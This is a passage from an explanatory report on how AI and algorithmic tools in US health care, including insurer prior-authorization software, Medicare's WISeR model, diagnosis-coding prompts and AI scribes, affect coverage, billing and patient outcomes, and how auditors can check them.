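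The third tool, nH Predict, came from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need nursing home care by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients. In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Even an excellent forecast should not be used as a limit in this way, because if similar patients typically need 17 days, roughly half of them will need longer.

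Families of UnitedHealth patients sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict to overrule treating physicians, although it knew that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions, and that the suit has no merit. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in late 2025.

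A US Senate subcommittee also investigated private Medicare insurers. Its October 2024 report, quoted in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*, accused them of "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". The subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the families' account, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from nH Predict.

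### Medicare's own experiment

All three disputes concern private insurers, whose contracts and software settings are mostly secret. A federal experiment is easier to examine. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It applies to traditional Medicare, the government-run branch, which had rarely required prior authorization before. WISeR is due to run through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one private company reviews requests with the help of AI or similar technology.

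The model covers 13 kinds of service, including epidural steroid injections, some neck and knee operations, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes (products for wounds that won't heal). It excludes emergency care.

There is a good case for checking these services. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of US health spending. Knee arthroscopy, in which a surgeon cleans out the joint through small cuts, is a well-known example of a treatment that does little for many patients. In a 2002 trial, people with arthritic knees did as well when surgeons only made the cuts.

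Price is a further problem with skin substitutes. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that traditional Medicare's spending on them grew from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. The number of patients receiving them rose only from about 60,900 to 98,000, while the average price per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200. Federal inspectors had reported odd billing patterns and several cases of fraud.

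Review can also make care fairer. Without it, a physician who tries physiotherapy first earns less than a colleague who injects everyone, and two patients with the same back pain may get different treatment at different clinics. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires reviewers to apply the same documentation rules to every request. But the same rule can be harder for some patients to meet. A man who lives two hours from the nearest physiotherapist may fail the criteria even though he needs the injection as much as anyone.

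Prior authorization is also the wrong way to correct an inflated price. CMS separately cut what Medicare pays for skin substitutes nationwide, and expected the cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. KFF concluded that the cut would probably save far more than WISeR. The reviews would then mostly affect the much larger group of patients treated for pain.

KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts the official 2026 estimate of improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion, or 7.3% of its payments, but this includes payments for proper care with incomplete paperwork. A vendor that denied all of those payments would reduce improper payments but might harm patients.

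### How WISeR handles a refusal

A clinic can ask for approval in advance, or it can treat the patient first and let the vendor review the bill before Medicare pays. The vendor normally has three days to answer an advance request, or two if a delay could seriously harm the patient. A licensed clinician must review every refusal before the vendor issues it.

After a refusal, the clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. Under the CMS guide, however, it can formally appeal only after it has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and been denied payment. The clinic, and sometimes the patient, therefore risks having to pay for an expensive procedure before anyone outside the vendor hears the case. Many will probably give up or choose another treatment.

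### What a refusal earns the vendor

CMS pays the vendors a share of the spending they avert. For a refusal of an advance request, the formula is

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in the area for an encounter involving that service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and it keeps the new vendor from getting credit for those savings. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's score on measures such as accuracy and speed.

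Press reports have put the share below 25%. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* repeats a figure of up to 20%. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

Suppose a vendor reviews 1,000 requests for a service with a benchmark of $5,000. The table assumes a discount of 8%.

| | Refuses 10% | Refuses 15% |
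|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 150 |
| Spending averted | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Vendor's 25% share | $125,000 | $187,500 |
| After the discount | $115,000 | $172,500 |
| With the worst quality multiplier | $103,500 | $155,250 |

Before adjustments, the vendor earns $62,500 for the extra 50 refusals. Even if it makes them so carelessly that its multiplier drops from the best level to the worst, it earns $155,250 instead of $115,000. The worst quality penalty cuts the vendor's pay by 10%, so a vendor that increases its lasting refusals by more than about 11% still earns more.

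CMS has other safeguards. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a vendor gets nothing for a refusal that it later reverses or that the clinic overturns on appeal, and the vendor must handle every resubmission at its own expense. In the example, if clinics overturned 38 of the extra 50 refusals, the careless vendor would be only $920 better off, and the cost of handling those 38 cases would probably turn that into a loss. CMS also audits decisions, and it can withhold payment or remove a vendor from the programme.

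These safeguards work best when clinics challenge refusals. In the example, the vendor earns $1,150 from an unchallenged refusal, correct or not, at almost no additional cost, and earns nothing from an approval.

An auditor should also check how many paid refusals involved a document that the clinic never sent. The CMS guide lets vendors refuse a request because of technical errors, and it doesn't clearly rule out paying them for these refusals as long as the request contains a few basic details. The agency's shorter summary, however, ties payment to requests that don't meet Medicare's coverage criteria.

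A similar conflict affects the exemption for reliable clinics. A clinic can skip these reviews if it submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and the vendor approves at least 90% of them. The vendor may lower this threshold but not raise it. A clinic with exactly ten requests misses the 90% threshold if the vendor refuses two, and the vendor can then keep earning money from refusing its requests.

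There are other ways to pay reviewers. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. A vendor paid this way would have less reason to refuse good requests, but also less reason to look hard for waste.

### The first year

The programme started badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the programme's design, sued CMS for its records and has published many of them. The records show that one request went unanswered for 83 days and that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of the two, Virtix Health in Washington State, refused more requests than it approved.

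CMS noticed some of the problems early and wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March, Hanson reports. It told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took responsibility for the backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. CMS asked Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and patterns of refusals. The letters to vendors document serious delays but not what happened to the patients. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

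Approval rates can be misleading. About a month before the launch, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Anyone who compared states only by approval rate might have concluded that Innovaccer's reviews were lenient.

Federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme. The state's vendor, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. Even if that is true, the software can still affect refusals, as with EviCore's dial, because it determines which requests reach a reviewer.

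Some patients have had more trouble getting care. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson describes, procedures that used to take about two weeks now needed four to eight weeks just for approval. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma farmer who drove two and a half hours each way every quarter for a spinal injection. This year, he had to make an extra trip because nobody had told him he needed approval. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a New Jersey physician says one of her patients went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. Individual stories can't show how common these problems are, but the last one suggests that refusing or delaying a service may lead to a larger bill elsewhere.

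The best evidence on how WISeR affected the amount of care is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in JAMA in October 2026. They compared the change in service use in the six states after WISeR's launch with the change in the rest of the country. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other WISeR services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the programme showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

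Neprash said it was not yet clear whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also covered only the first six months, when the backlogs were at their worst, so some patients may have been waiting for treatment rather than going without it. Researchers would have to track patients' pain, mobility and later hospital visits to find out whether they were better or worse off.

WISeR may not last until 2031. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that CMS should have submitted the programme's founding notice to Congress before it took effect (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal of WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress passed a temporary spending law without the ban. Hanson says that law expires on 11 December.

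### What appeals can prove

Critics of automated review often point out that most appeals succeed. In 2023, according to federal data, private Medicare insurers refused about 3.2 million requests (6.4%) in full or in part. Patients and clinics appealed 11.7% of those refusals and won 81.7% of the appeals.

Out of every 1,000 refusals, 117 were appealed and 96 of those appeals succeeded. The insurers therefore made between 96 mistakes, if all 883 unappealed refusals were correct, and 979, if all of them were wrong. The appeal figures alone can't narrow this range, because people choose which refusals to appeal. Clinics put their effort into the cases they expect to win, which makes insurers look worse than they are. But the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, and their refusals may be among the worst mistakes.

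A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. If the clinic forgot to send a scan and adds it on appeal, both decisions may be right on the evidence available at the time. In that case, the problem was the clinic's incomplete paperwork or an unclear request from the insurer.

The claim about nH Predict has the same weakness, but to a greater degree. The families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 refusals never tested. The 90% reversal rate therefore doesn't measure the tool's error rate, but it is still a good reason for the company to investigate whether its other refusals were any better.

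A low rate of reversal on appeal would not show that an insurer's initial decisions were right, because the appeal reviewer may work for the same company, use the same criteria and see the first decision before making her own.

A random sample of refusals avoids most of these problems. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department drew one of 250 requests that 15 of the largest private Medicare insurers had refused during one week in June 2019. Experts concluded that 13% of them had met Medicare's coverage rules. At the same rate, about 416,000 of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would have been wrong. That estimate is rough at best, because the sample was small and the software has changed since 2019. But the sample shows that a large majority of refusals can be correct under the rules even when most appeals succeed.

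### What the law requires

Since 2024, federal rules have required private Medicare insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these exist. The insurer must consider the patient's circumstances, including medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In February 2024 guidance, CMS said an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone.

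California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar ideas to health plans and insurers that the state regulates. It bars AI from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for licensed physicians or other licensed professionals competent to evaluate the clinical question. An insurer that uses AI must base its decisions on the patient's own history and circumstances, not only on group data. It must also review the tool's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect the tool.

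Other states have followed with differently worded laws. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity and use independent judgement. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, and lets its insurance regulator audit how companies use them. Maryland and Nebraska have also passed laws. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post, notes that Washington, Texas and Arizona all prohibit refusals by AI alone. All three are WISeR states, but their insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare. State laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, and most Americans with job-based insurance are covered this way.

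### What a physician's signature achieves

Requiring a physician to make the decision has benefits. The physician has a licence to lose, and a patient or regulator can find out who decided and ask for reasons. The requirement also stops an insurer from refusing thousands of requests at almost no cost.

How much that cost deters an insurer depends on the price of the care. Suppose a physician reviewer costs $150 an hour. A two-minute review then costs $5 and a ten-minute review costs $25. The insurer would lose money by paying for a proper ten-minute review of a $20 blood test. In the WISeR example, a lasting refusal of a $5,000 service earns the vendor $1,150, so even an hour of a physician's time is worth paying for.

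Most of these laws let the employer set the conditions of the review. Cigna's physicians signed the PxDx refusals, so a rule requiring only a signature would have made no difference. Arizona's requirement of personal review and California's requirement of competence are harder to meet when physicians sign cases in batches of 50. But neither law sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would need the company's logs to prove a breach.

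Physicians are also prone to automation bias, and critics of WISeR quoted by TechTarget doubt that reviewers with heavy workloads will resist the software's recommendations. The insurer's financial interest adds to this problem, because wrongly approving a request makes the insurer pay for care it did not owe, while wrongly refusing one usually saves it money, and most patients never appeal. A manager can influence reviewers without telling them to refuse more, for example by asking them to explain only their approvals or by renewing the contracts of the fastest reviewers.

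Even an honest reviewer with plenty of time sees only one request at a time, so, like the physician with the glipizide alert, she can't tell how a change to the settings has affected everyone else.

An auditor can check for wrongful refusals by drawing 200 refusals at random and giving the original requests, without the decisions, to physicians who are paid the same whatever they conclude. She should mix in some approvals so that the physicians don't assume every case is a refusal. If they would have approved 26 of the 200 refusals, the error rate among refusals is about 13%, and probably between 9% and 18%. She also needs to know how long the first reviewer spent on each case, every change to the automatic approval score, and the terms of the reviewers' bonuses.

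The penalty for a wrong refusal has to be larger when fewer of them are caught. When a clinic wins an appeal under WISeR, CMS takes back the vendor's payment for that case. Apart from its handling costs, the vendor is no worse off than if it had approved the request. If audits and appeals together catch one wrong refusal in 20, a vendor that earns $1,150 for each wrong refusal would have to lose about $23,000 each time it was caught before wrong refusals became unprofitable.

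## Checking for the hospital's or practice's own revenue

A hospital or medical group can profit from the advice its physicians follow. It chooses many of its software's prompts, so it can favour the ones that raise its income. The software may suggest diagnoses that increase risk-adjusted payment, draft notes that support larger bills, or recommend tests that the hospital sells. Other tools cut spending, which benefits a medical group paid under capitation.

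### From a blood test to a larger payment

Suppose the 78-year-old woman with weak kidneys belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan. A diagnosis prompt could affect her plan's income in five steps:

1. Before her visit, software searches her records. It finds two eGFR results below 45, taken four months apart, but no kidney disease on her list of diagnoses.
2. When her physician opens the chart, a prompt suggests "chronic kidney disease, stage 3b" and offers buttons to add, reject or postpone it.
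3. The physician clicks "add". The software may also put a sentence in her note, such as "stable, continue to monitor".
4. The clinic includes the diagnosis in its bill, and the insurer reports it to CMS.
5. CMS raises the woman's risk score and pays the insurer more for her the following year.

CMS's risk model for 2026 gives this stage of kidney disease a weight of 0.127 for a woman of her age who lives at home and isn't on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. CMS then divides by 1.067 to keep the average score near 1, and takes off 5.9% because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare. With a round base rate of $12,000 a year (the real rate varies by county and plan), the diagnosis adds

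$12,000 × 0.127 ÷ 1.067 × (1 − 0.059) = about $1,344

A medical group that receives 85% of the payment gains about $1,142 from one click.

This prompt is medically sound because two low results more than three months apart meet the usual definition of chronic kidney disease. But suppose the group loosens the search to include patients with a single low result. The software flags another 400 people, physicians accept the prompt for 200 of them, and 100 of those turn out to have been only dehydrated. Medicare then pays about $134,400 a year for a disease those 100 patients don't have, and another physician may withhold a useful drug because of the false diagnosis.

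The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* explains that even a true diagnosis counts toward payment only if the record of a face-to-face visit supports it. For an outpatient visit, the condition must also have required or affected the patient's care at that visit. An automatic "continue to monitor" beside a kidney diagnosis can make a note appear to meet this rule when nobody discussed the patient's kidneys.

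### Diagnoses without care

In October 2024, the HHS inspector general reported that diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, or in chart reviews linked to them, led to an estimated $7.5 billion in Medicare Advantage payments for 2023, covering 1.7 million people. No other record from 2022 showed a visit, test or treatment for these conditions. Insurers often arrange the assessments at patients' homes.

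Some of the missing care may reflect incomplete data. Where it doesn't, either the diagnoses were wrong or patients went without care for serious illnesses that their insurers knew about. The second possibility is worse for patients, and checking whether each diagnosis was accurate would miss it.

The inspector general also audits individual insurers. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026) is part of a series on diagnoses with a high risk of miscoding. A typical example is an acute stroke recorded at an office visit for a patient with no hospital stay around that time. In such cases, the physician has usually recorded an old stroke as a new one.

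### Settlements over added diagnoses

Kaiser's January 2026 settlement is the largest so far over Medicare Advantage risk adjustment, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million*. Kaiser combines an insurer with medical groups, so the organisation that directed the physicians also gained financially from their diagnoses.

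The government alleged that between 2009 and 2018, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then sent physicians queries urging them to add these to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year later. Kaiser allegedly set targets for physicians, singled out those who fell short and tied bonuses to the results. Physicians and Kaiser's auditors warned that the practice was improper. Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente to pay $556M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud claims* puts the alleged total at about half a million diagnoses and $1 billion in extra payments, or roughly $2,000 per diagnosis.

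The Department of Justice describes data mining but does not mention AI, and the period at issue ended before language models were in clinical use. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing and said the settlement concerned historical documentation practices, according to the Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026). No court has determined liability.

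Two earlier settlements also concerned searches of old records. Cigna paid $172 million in 2023 to settle government allegations that it used chart reviews to add diagnoses but did not withdraw those the reviews failed to support. Independent Health agreed in 2024 to pay up to about $100 million over allegations that its subsidiary searched charts and queried physicians in return for a share of the extra payments. An auditor should therefore ask whether a tool ever suggests removing a diagnosis, and whether its vendor earns more when physicians add one.

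A Senate report in January 2026 accused UnitedHealth Group of "gaming" risk adjustment, according to KFF Health News. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from Trilliant Health, says a recent Senate staff report documented many examples of software used to generate diagnoses for higher payments. The settlements show that an organisation can do the same with databases, staff and pressure on physicians. AI can make the search for diagnoses much cheaper and can query the physician while the patient is still in the room.

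### AI note-writing and larger bills

An AI scribe records the conversation between a physician and a patient, drafts the note, and may also suggest billing codes. US physicians bill most office visits at one of five levels, depending on the complexity of the decisions or the time spent. More detailed notes can support a higher level for the same visit.

Vendors first sold scribes as a remedy for burnout. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, a policy brief, describes a shift towards selling them as a source of revenue. In 2025, for example, the vendor Ambience said that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

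Independent estimates of the revenue from AI scribes are modest. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units, the points that Medicare converts into dollars, per visit and 1.81 more per week. They also had 0.80 more visits a week. Insurers did not deny their claims more often. HIT Consultant reports that a separate study in JAMA found a gain of $167.37 per clinician per month, attributed to additional visits.

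Figures from vendors and their customers are much higher. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a customer report on the vendor Suki, in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a brief for insurers, quotes another vendor's claim of $13,000 a year.

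| Estimate | Comparison with clinicians who had no scribe | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA study | Yes | About $2,000 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | Yes | $3,044 |
| Suki customer report | None reported | About $12,000 |
| Other vendor's claim | None reported | $13,000 |

An academic study, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), found a much larger effect. It followed 1,868 physicians as a health network gave them access to a scribe at different times. Access raised their output by about 35 work units a month, or 21%. Physicians had five or six more visits a month and billed about three more visits at the two highest levels.

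Those visits don't seem to account for the whole increase. In the paper, a short, simple visit is worth 1.30 units and a long, complex one 2.80. Six extra complex visits would add 16.8 units, and moving three other visits from simple to complex would add 4.5. The remaining 14 or so of the 35 units may have come from procedures or other services.

Aslim and colleagues conclude that the extra complexity reflects care physicians actually delivered, because scribes capture visits more completely. But they report no check of the notes against the recordings, so they can't rule out inflated billing. Physicians accepted 80% to 90% of the AI's text without changes, and accepted more as they gained experience. The text may have been good, but many physicians earn bonuses based on work units, so they have little financial reason to delete a detail that supports a higher bill.

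Trilliant Health examined six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. These increases are weak evidence of AI's effect on billing because the analysis had no comparison group, scribes became common only towards the end of the period, and the billing rules changed in 2021.

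### Fuller records or inflated ones

Hospitals accused of inflating their coding can reasonably reply that earlier notes left out real illness. A tired physician may treat four conditions and write down two. Trilliant Health thinks past under-recording is a likelier cause of the increase than fraud. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) also points to an ageing population, the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals and changes in coding guidelines. It adds that insurers who accuse hospitals of inflation tell investors that their members are getting sicker.

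The dispute over anaemia after childbirth shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Hospitals receive more for admissions with certain complications, including this anaemia. Wennberg and colleagues found that in hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3% between 2022 and 2025, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In other hospitals, the share with the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%.

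The fast-growing hospitals began well below the others, so they may have been missing real cases. That could explain an increase to about 8%, but it is less convincing for 12.3%. Flat transfusion rates don't show whether the extra cases were real, because many anaemic women need iron rather than blood. The chart audit is stronger evidence, since fewer than 20% of the audited cases at one hospital system with unusually rapid growth met clinical criteria. But an insurer carried out the audit, and the evidence for AI's role comes from timing and published announcements rather than a comparison of hospitals with and without the tools.

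*Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a later estimate by the insurers' association that more intensive coding had added $942 million to its companies' costs through 2025. *There's another reason to scoff at AI* (Digital Trends) reports that hospitals with the fastest growth classified more bowel operations as complex, although intensive care, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. That pattern is more suspicious than one missing treatment, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

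An auditor can combine several kinds of data:

| Data | Fuller recording | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | They meet criteria agreed in advance | They are borderline, old or missing |
| Recording of the visit | Physician and patient discussed the condition | It appears only in the note |
| Later care | Monitoring or treatment follows where needed | Nobody acts on the diagnosis |
| Conditions that don't affect payment | They rise too | Only paid conditions rise |
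| Corrections | The tool also removes errors | It only adds diagnoses |

Changes in payment rules offer another test. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a risk model under which it no longer pays extra for stable angina, a kind of chest pain. If a clinic's prompts for angina disappeared while its patients stayed the same, the clinic was probably using them to increase payment rather than to find illness.

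The recordings could settle many disputes, but some tools don't keep them. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) warns that this limits independent checks and that few have been done. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied kept recordings for 30 days, so an auditor who arrived a month after a bill would be too late. A hospital could keep a random sample for longer, with patients' consent.

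Even accurate notes can raise spending without improving care. Participants in a workshop run by the Peterson Health Technology Institute generally favoured lowering prices to compensate. Some insurers instead cut payments for all high-level visits, which also penalises small and rural practices that never bought an AI scribe. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the companies selling the tools blame the billing system rather than AI. Their argument has some merit because the system pays for documentation, but they also use that fact to market their products.

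### Prompts for profitable tests

Extra tests can benefit patients. In *Nature Medicine* in 2021, Yao and colleagues reported a trial of a Mayo Clinic tool that reads the heart's electrical trace and flags patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly. Physicians could then order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The trial randomised primary care teams caring for 22,641 patients.

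With the tool, 2.1% of patients received a new diagnosis of a weak heart within 90 days, compared with 1.6% without it. The share who had an echocardiogram was 19.2% with the tool and 18.2% without it. There was roughly one extra diagnosis for every two extra scans, though the difference in scans could be due to chance. Mayo had a financial interest in the tool and sells the scans, but the extra scans are worthwhile for patients if early treatment helps them.

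A hospital could later lower the tool's threshold and still cite the trial. If the next 1,000 scans found only ten weak hearts, the hospital would earn as much per scan while patients gained far less. An auditor should therefore compare the yield of the extra tests after each change with the yield in the trial. The auditor should also check whether the prompt offers less profitable alternatives, such as a repeat examination instead of a scan, because omitting them leaves the physician with fewer good choices.

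### Tools that aim to reduce spending

Some tests and treatments should be discouraged. In a 2024 trial in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for example, Persell and colleagues randomised 60 primary care clinics to education alone or education plus alerts about three kinds of overuse in older patients. The alerts described possible harms and prompted clinicians to justify going ahead.

After 18 months, annual prostate cancer blood tests in men aged 76 and over had fallen by 8.7 more per 100 patients in the alert group. Urine tests without a specific reason fell by 5.5 more per 100 women, and overtreatment of diabetes by 1.4 more per 100 patients. The researchers found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections or high blood sugar. But among diabetic patients who had been overtreated, dangerously high long-term blood sugar became slightly more common, by 0.47 per 100, a harm that test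 counts alone would not have shown.

Suggesting cheaper drugs can also save patients money. In a randomised trial at NYU Langone Health, Desai and colleagues (2022) showed some prescribers lower-cost alternatives based on each patient's insurance. Patients' out-of-pocket costs fell by 11.2% where the software had an alternative, and by 38.9% for the most expensive drug classes. The trial didn't measure whether patients did as well on the alternatives. Patients are more likely to take a drug they can afford, but ranking drugs by price could favour glipizide for the woman with kidney disease.

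In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, a model identified cancer patients at high risk of dying within six months, and oncologists received prompts to discuss those patients' goals. Manz and colleagues (2023) found that among patients who died, the share receiving cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. A later analysis in *NEJM AI* estimated that spending in the last six months of life was about $75 a day lower. The prompts did not measurably change hospice use or intensive care. Avoiding futile treatment can spare a dying patient suffering, but these figures don't show whether each patient received the care she wanted.

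### Paying oncologists to follow a pathway

A cancer pathway is a short list of preferred treatments for a particular cancer and stage. The list usually ranks them by effectiveness, then side effects, then cost. Software shows the list to the oncologist and records whether she follows it.

Practices can earn more by choosing expensive infused drugs. Medicare generally pays a practice the drug's average sales price plus 6%, before budget cuts, which adds $600 for a $10,000 drug and $60 for a $1,000 one. To partly offset this incentive, the insurer Anthem offered practices $350 a month for each patient on one of its treatment pathways. But that payment also gives a practice a reason to keep a patient on the pathway when she needs something else.

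An early study by Neubauer and colleagues (2010) followed 1,409 lung cancer patients and found that outpatient costs were 35% lower for those treated on a pathway, with similar survival. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed, and several of the researchers worked for the company behind the pathway.

Bekelman and colleagues (2020) studied Anthem's programme as it expanded across states. Prescribing of the recommended drugs rose by about 5 percentage points, and spending on cancer drugs rose by about $3,300 per patient over six months. Total spending did not change significantly. The programme may have improved treatment, but the study measured prescribing and spending rather than survival. Even a pathway funded by an insurer can therefore raise drug costs if the best treatment is expensive.

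An auditor should ask for the evidence behind each choice, its cost, and the reasons oncologists gave for leaving the pathway. A payment that requires 100% adherence is dangerous because some patients always have good reasons for different treatment. A lower target allows these exceptions, and an independent panel can check whether they were sensible.

### Medicare's abandoned imaging requirement

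Congress tried to make decision support compulsory for expensive scans. A 2014 law required clinicians to consult approved software before ordering an outpatient CT, MRI or similar scan for a Medicare patient. The software would compare the order with criteria for appropriate use. Clinicians could ignore its advice, but Medicare would not pay for the scan unless the bill showed that they had consulted it.

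In an earlier Medicare demonstration, the software found no relevant criteria for about two-thirds of orders for scans, Hussey and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2015. Among the orders it could rate, about a third of the total, the inappropriate share fell from 11.1% to 6.4%.

The payment rule also penalized the wrong people. The clinician who ordered the scan had to consult the software, but the radiologist and imaging centre were not paid if she didn't. They also depended on her to pass on the right codes. During a trial period in 2020, only 9% to 10% of affected bills contained enough information to qualify for payment.

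CMS postponed the penalties several times, then paused the programme and removed its regulations, effective January 2024. It concluded that its payment system could not reliably identify which bills the requirement covered. Enforcement would have led to bills being wrongly refused and might have left patients to pay them. The law remains, but clinicians no longer have to follow the requirement. Much of the trouble came from incomplete criteria and the attempt to use bills to prove that a consultation took place, so the programme's failure is not good evidence against imaging advice in general.

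### The same tool under different payments

Suppose a hospital uses the same heart model for patients under three kinds of contract. An echocardiogram costs the hospital $200, and fee-for-service pays $300 for it. The 2026 risk weight for heart failure is 0.36, so a newly recorded case is worth about $3,810 a year at the base rate given earlier.

| Payment | Expected gain or loss if 8% of scans find new heart failure | Financial pressure on the threshold |
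|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | $300 − $200 = $100 gain | Lower, for more scans |
| Capitation without risk adjustment | $200 loss | Higher, for fewer scans |
| Capitation with risk adjustment | 8% × $3,810 − $200 = about $105 gain | Lower, until too few scans find the disease |

The third row assumes that the medical group receives the whole payment and that a physician properly records the disease at a visit. The group breaks even when about 5.2% of scans find heart failure. If only 2% do, it loses about $124 per scan. Capitation can therefore encourage tests that find well-paid diagnoses and discourage equally useful tests that don't. The calculation leaves out savings from preventing hospital stays. Those savings would favour more scans under either form of capitation.

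An auditor can look for this influence by comparing patients with the same predicted risk but different insurance. If physicians order scans for 40% of fee-for-service patients and 20% of capitated ones, she should check whether the tool's threshold or wording differs between the two groups. Patients' own costs and insurers' approval rules could produce the same gap. A setting that uses the type of payment to decide who sees a prompt would be much stronger evidence than the gap alone, especially if the hospital can't give a clinical reason for it.

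## Testing whether the advice helps patients

A hospital can remove all financial influence from a tool and may still not know whether the tool helps patients. Studies of CDS usually measure either what clinicians did, such as how many patients received the recommended drug (*process measures*), or what happened to patients, such as survival, complications or symptoms (*patient outcomes*). Process measures often improve without much change in patient outcomes.

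### Recommended care and its results

A 2020 BMJ paper by Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. Clinical decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. But in the 30 trials that measured clinical results, such as controlled blood pressure, the share of patients who reached the target rose by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. These trials came before language models, so they are a poor guide to the newest tools.

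More recent reviews are narrower. *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* pooled seven studies of software that helps physicians choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection. The odds of death were 24% lower with the software, with a plausible range from 43% lower to 1% higher. Results varied widely between studies. One found more deaths after the software was introduced, but it did not adjust for differences between the patients treated before and after.

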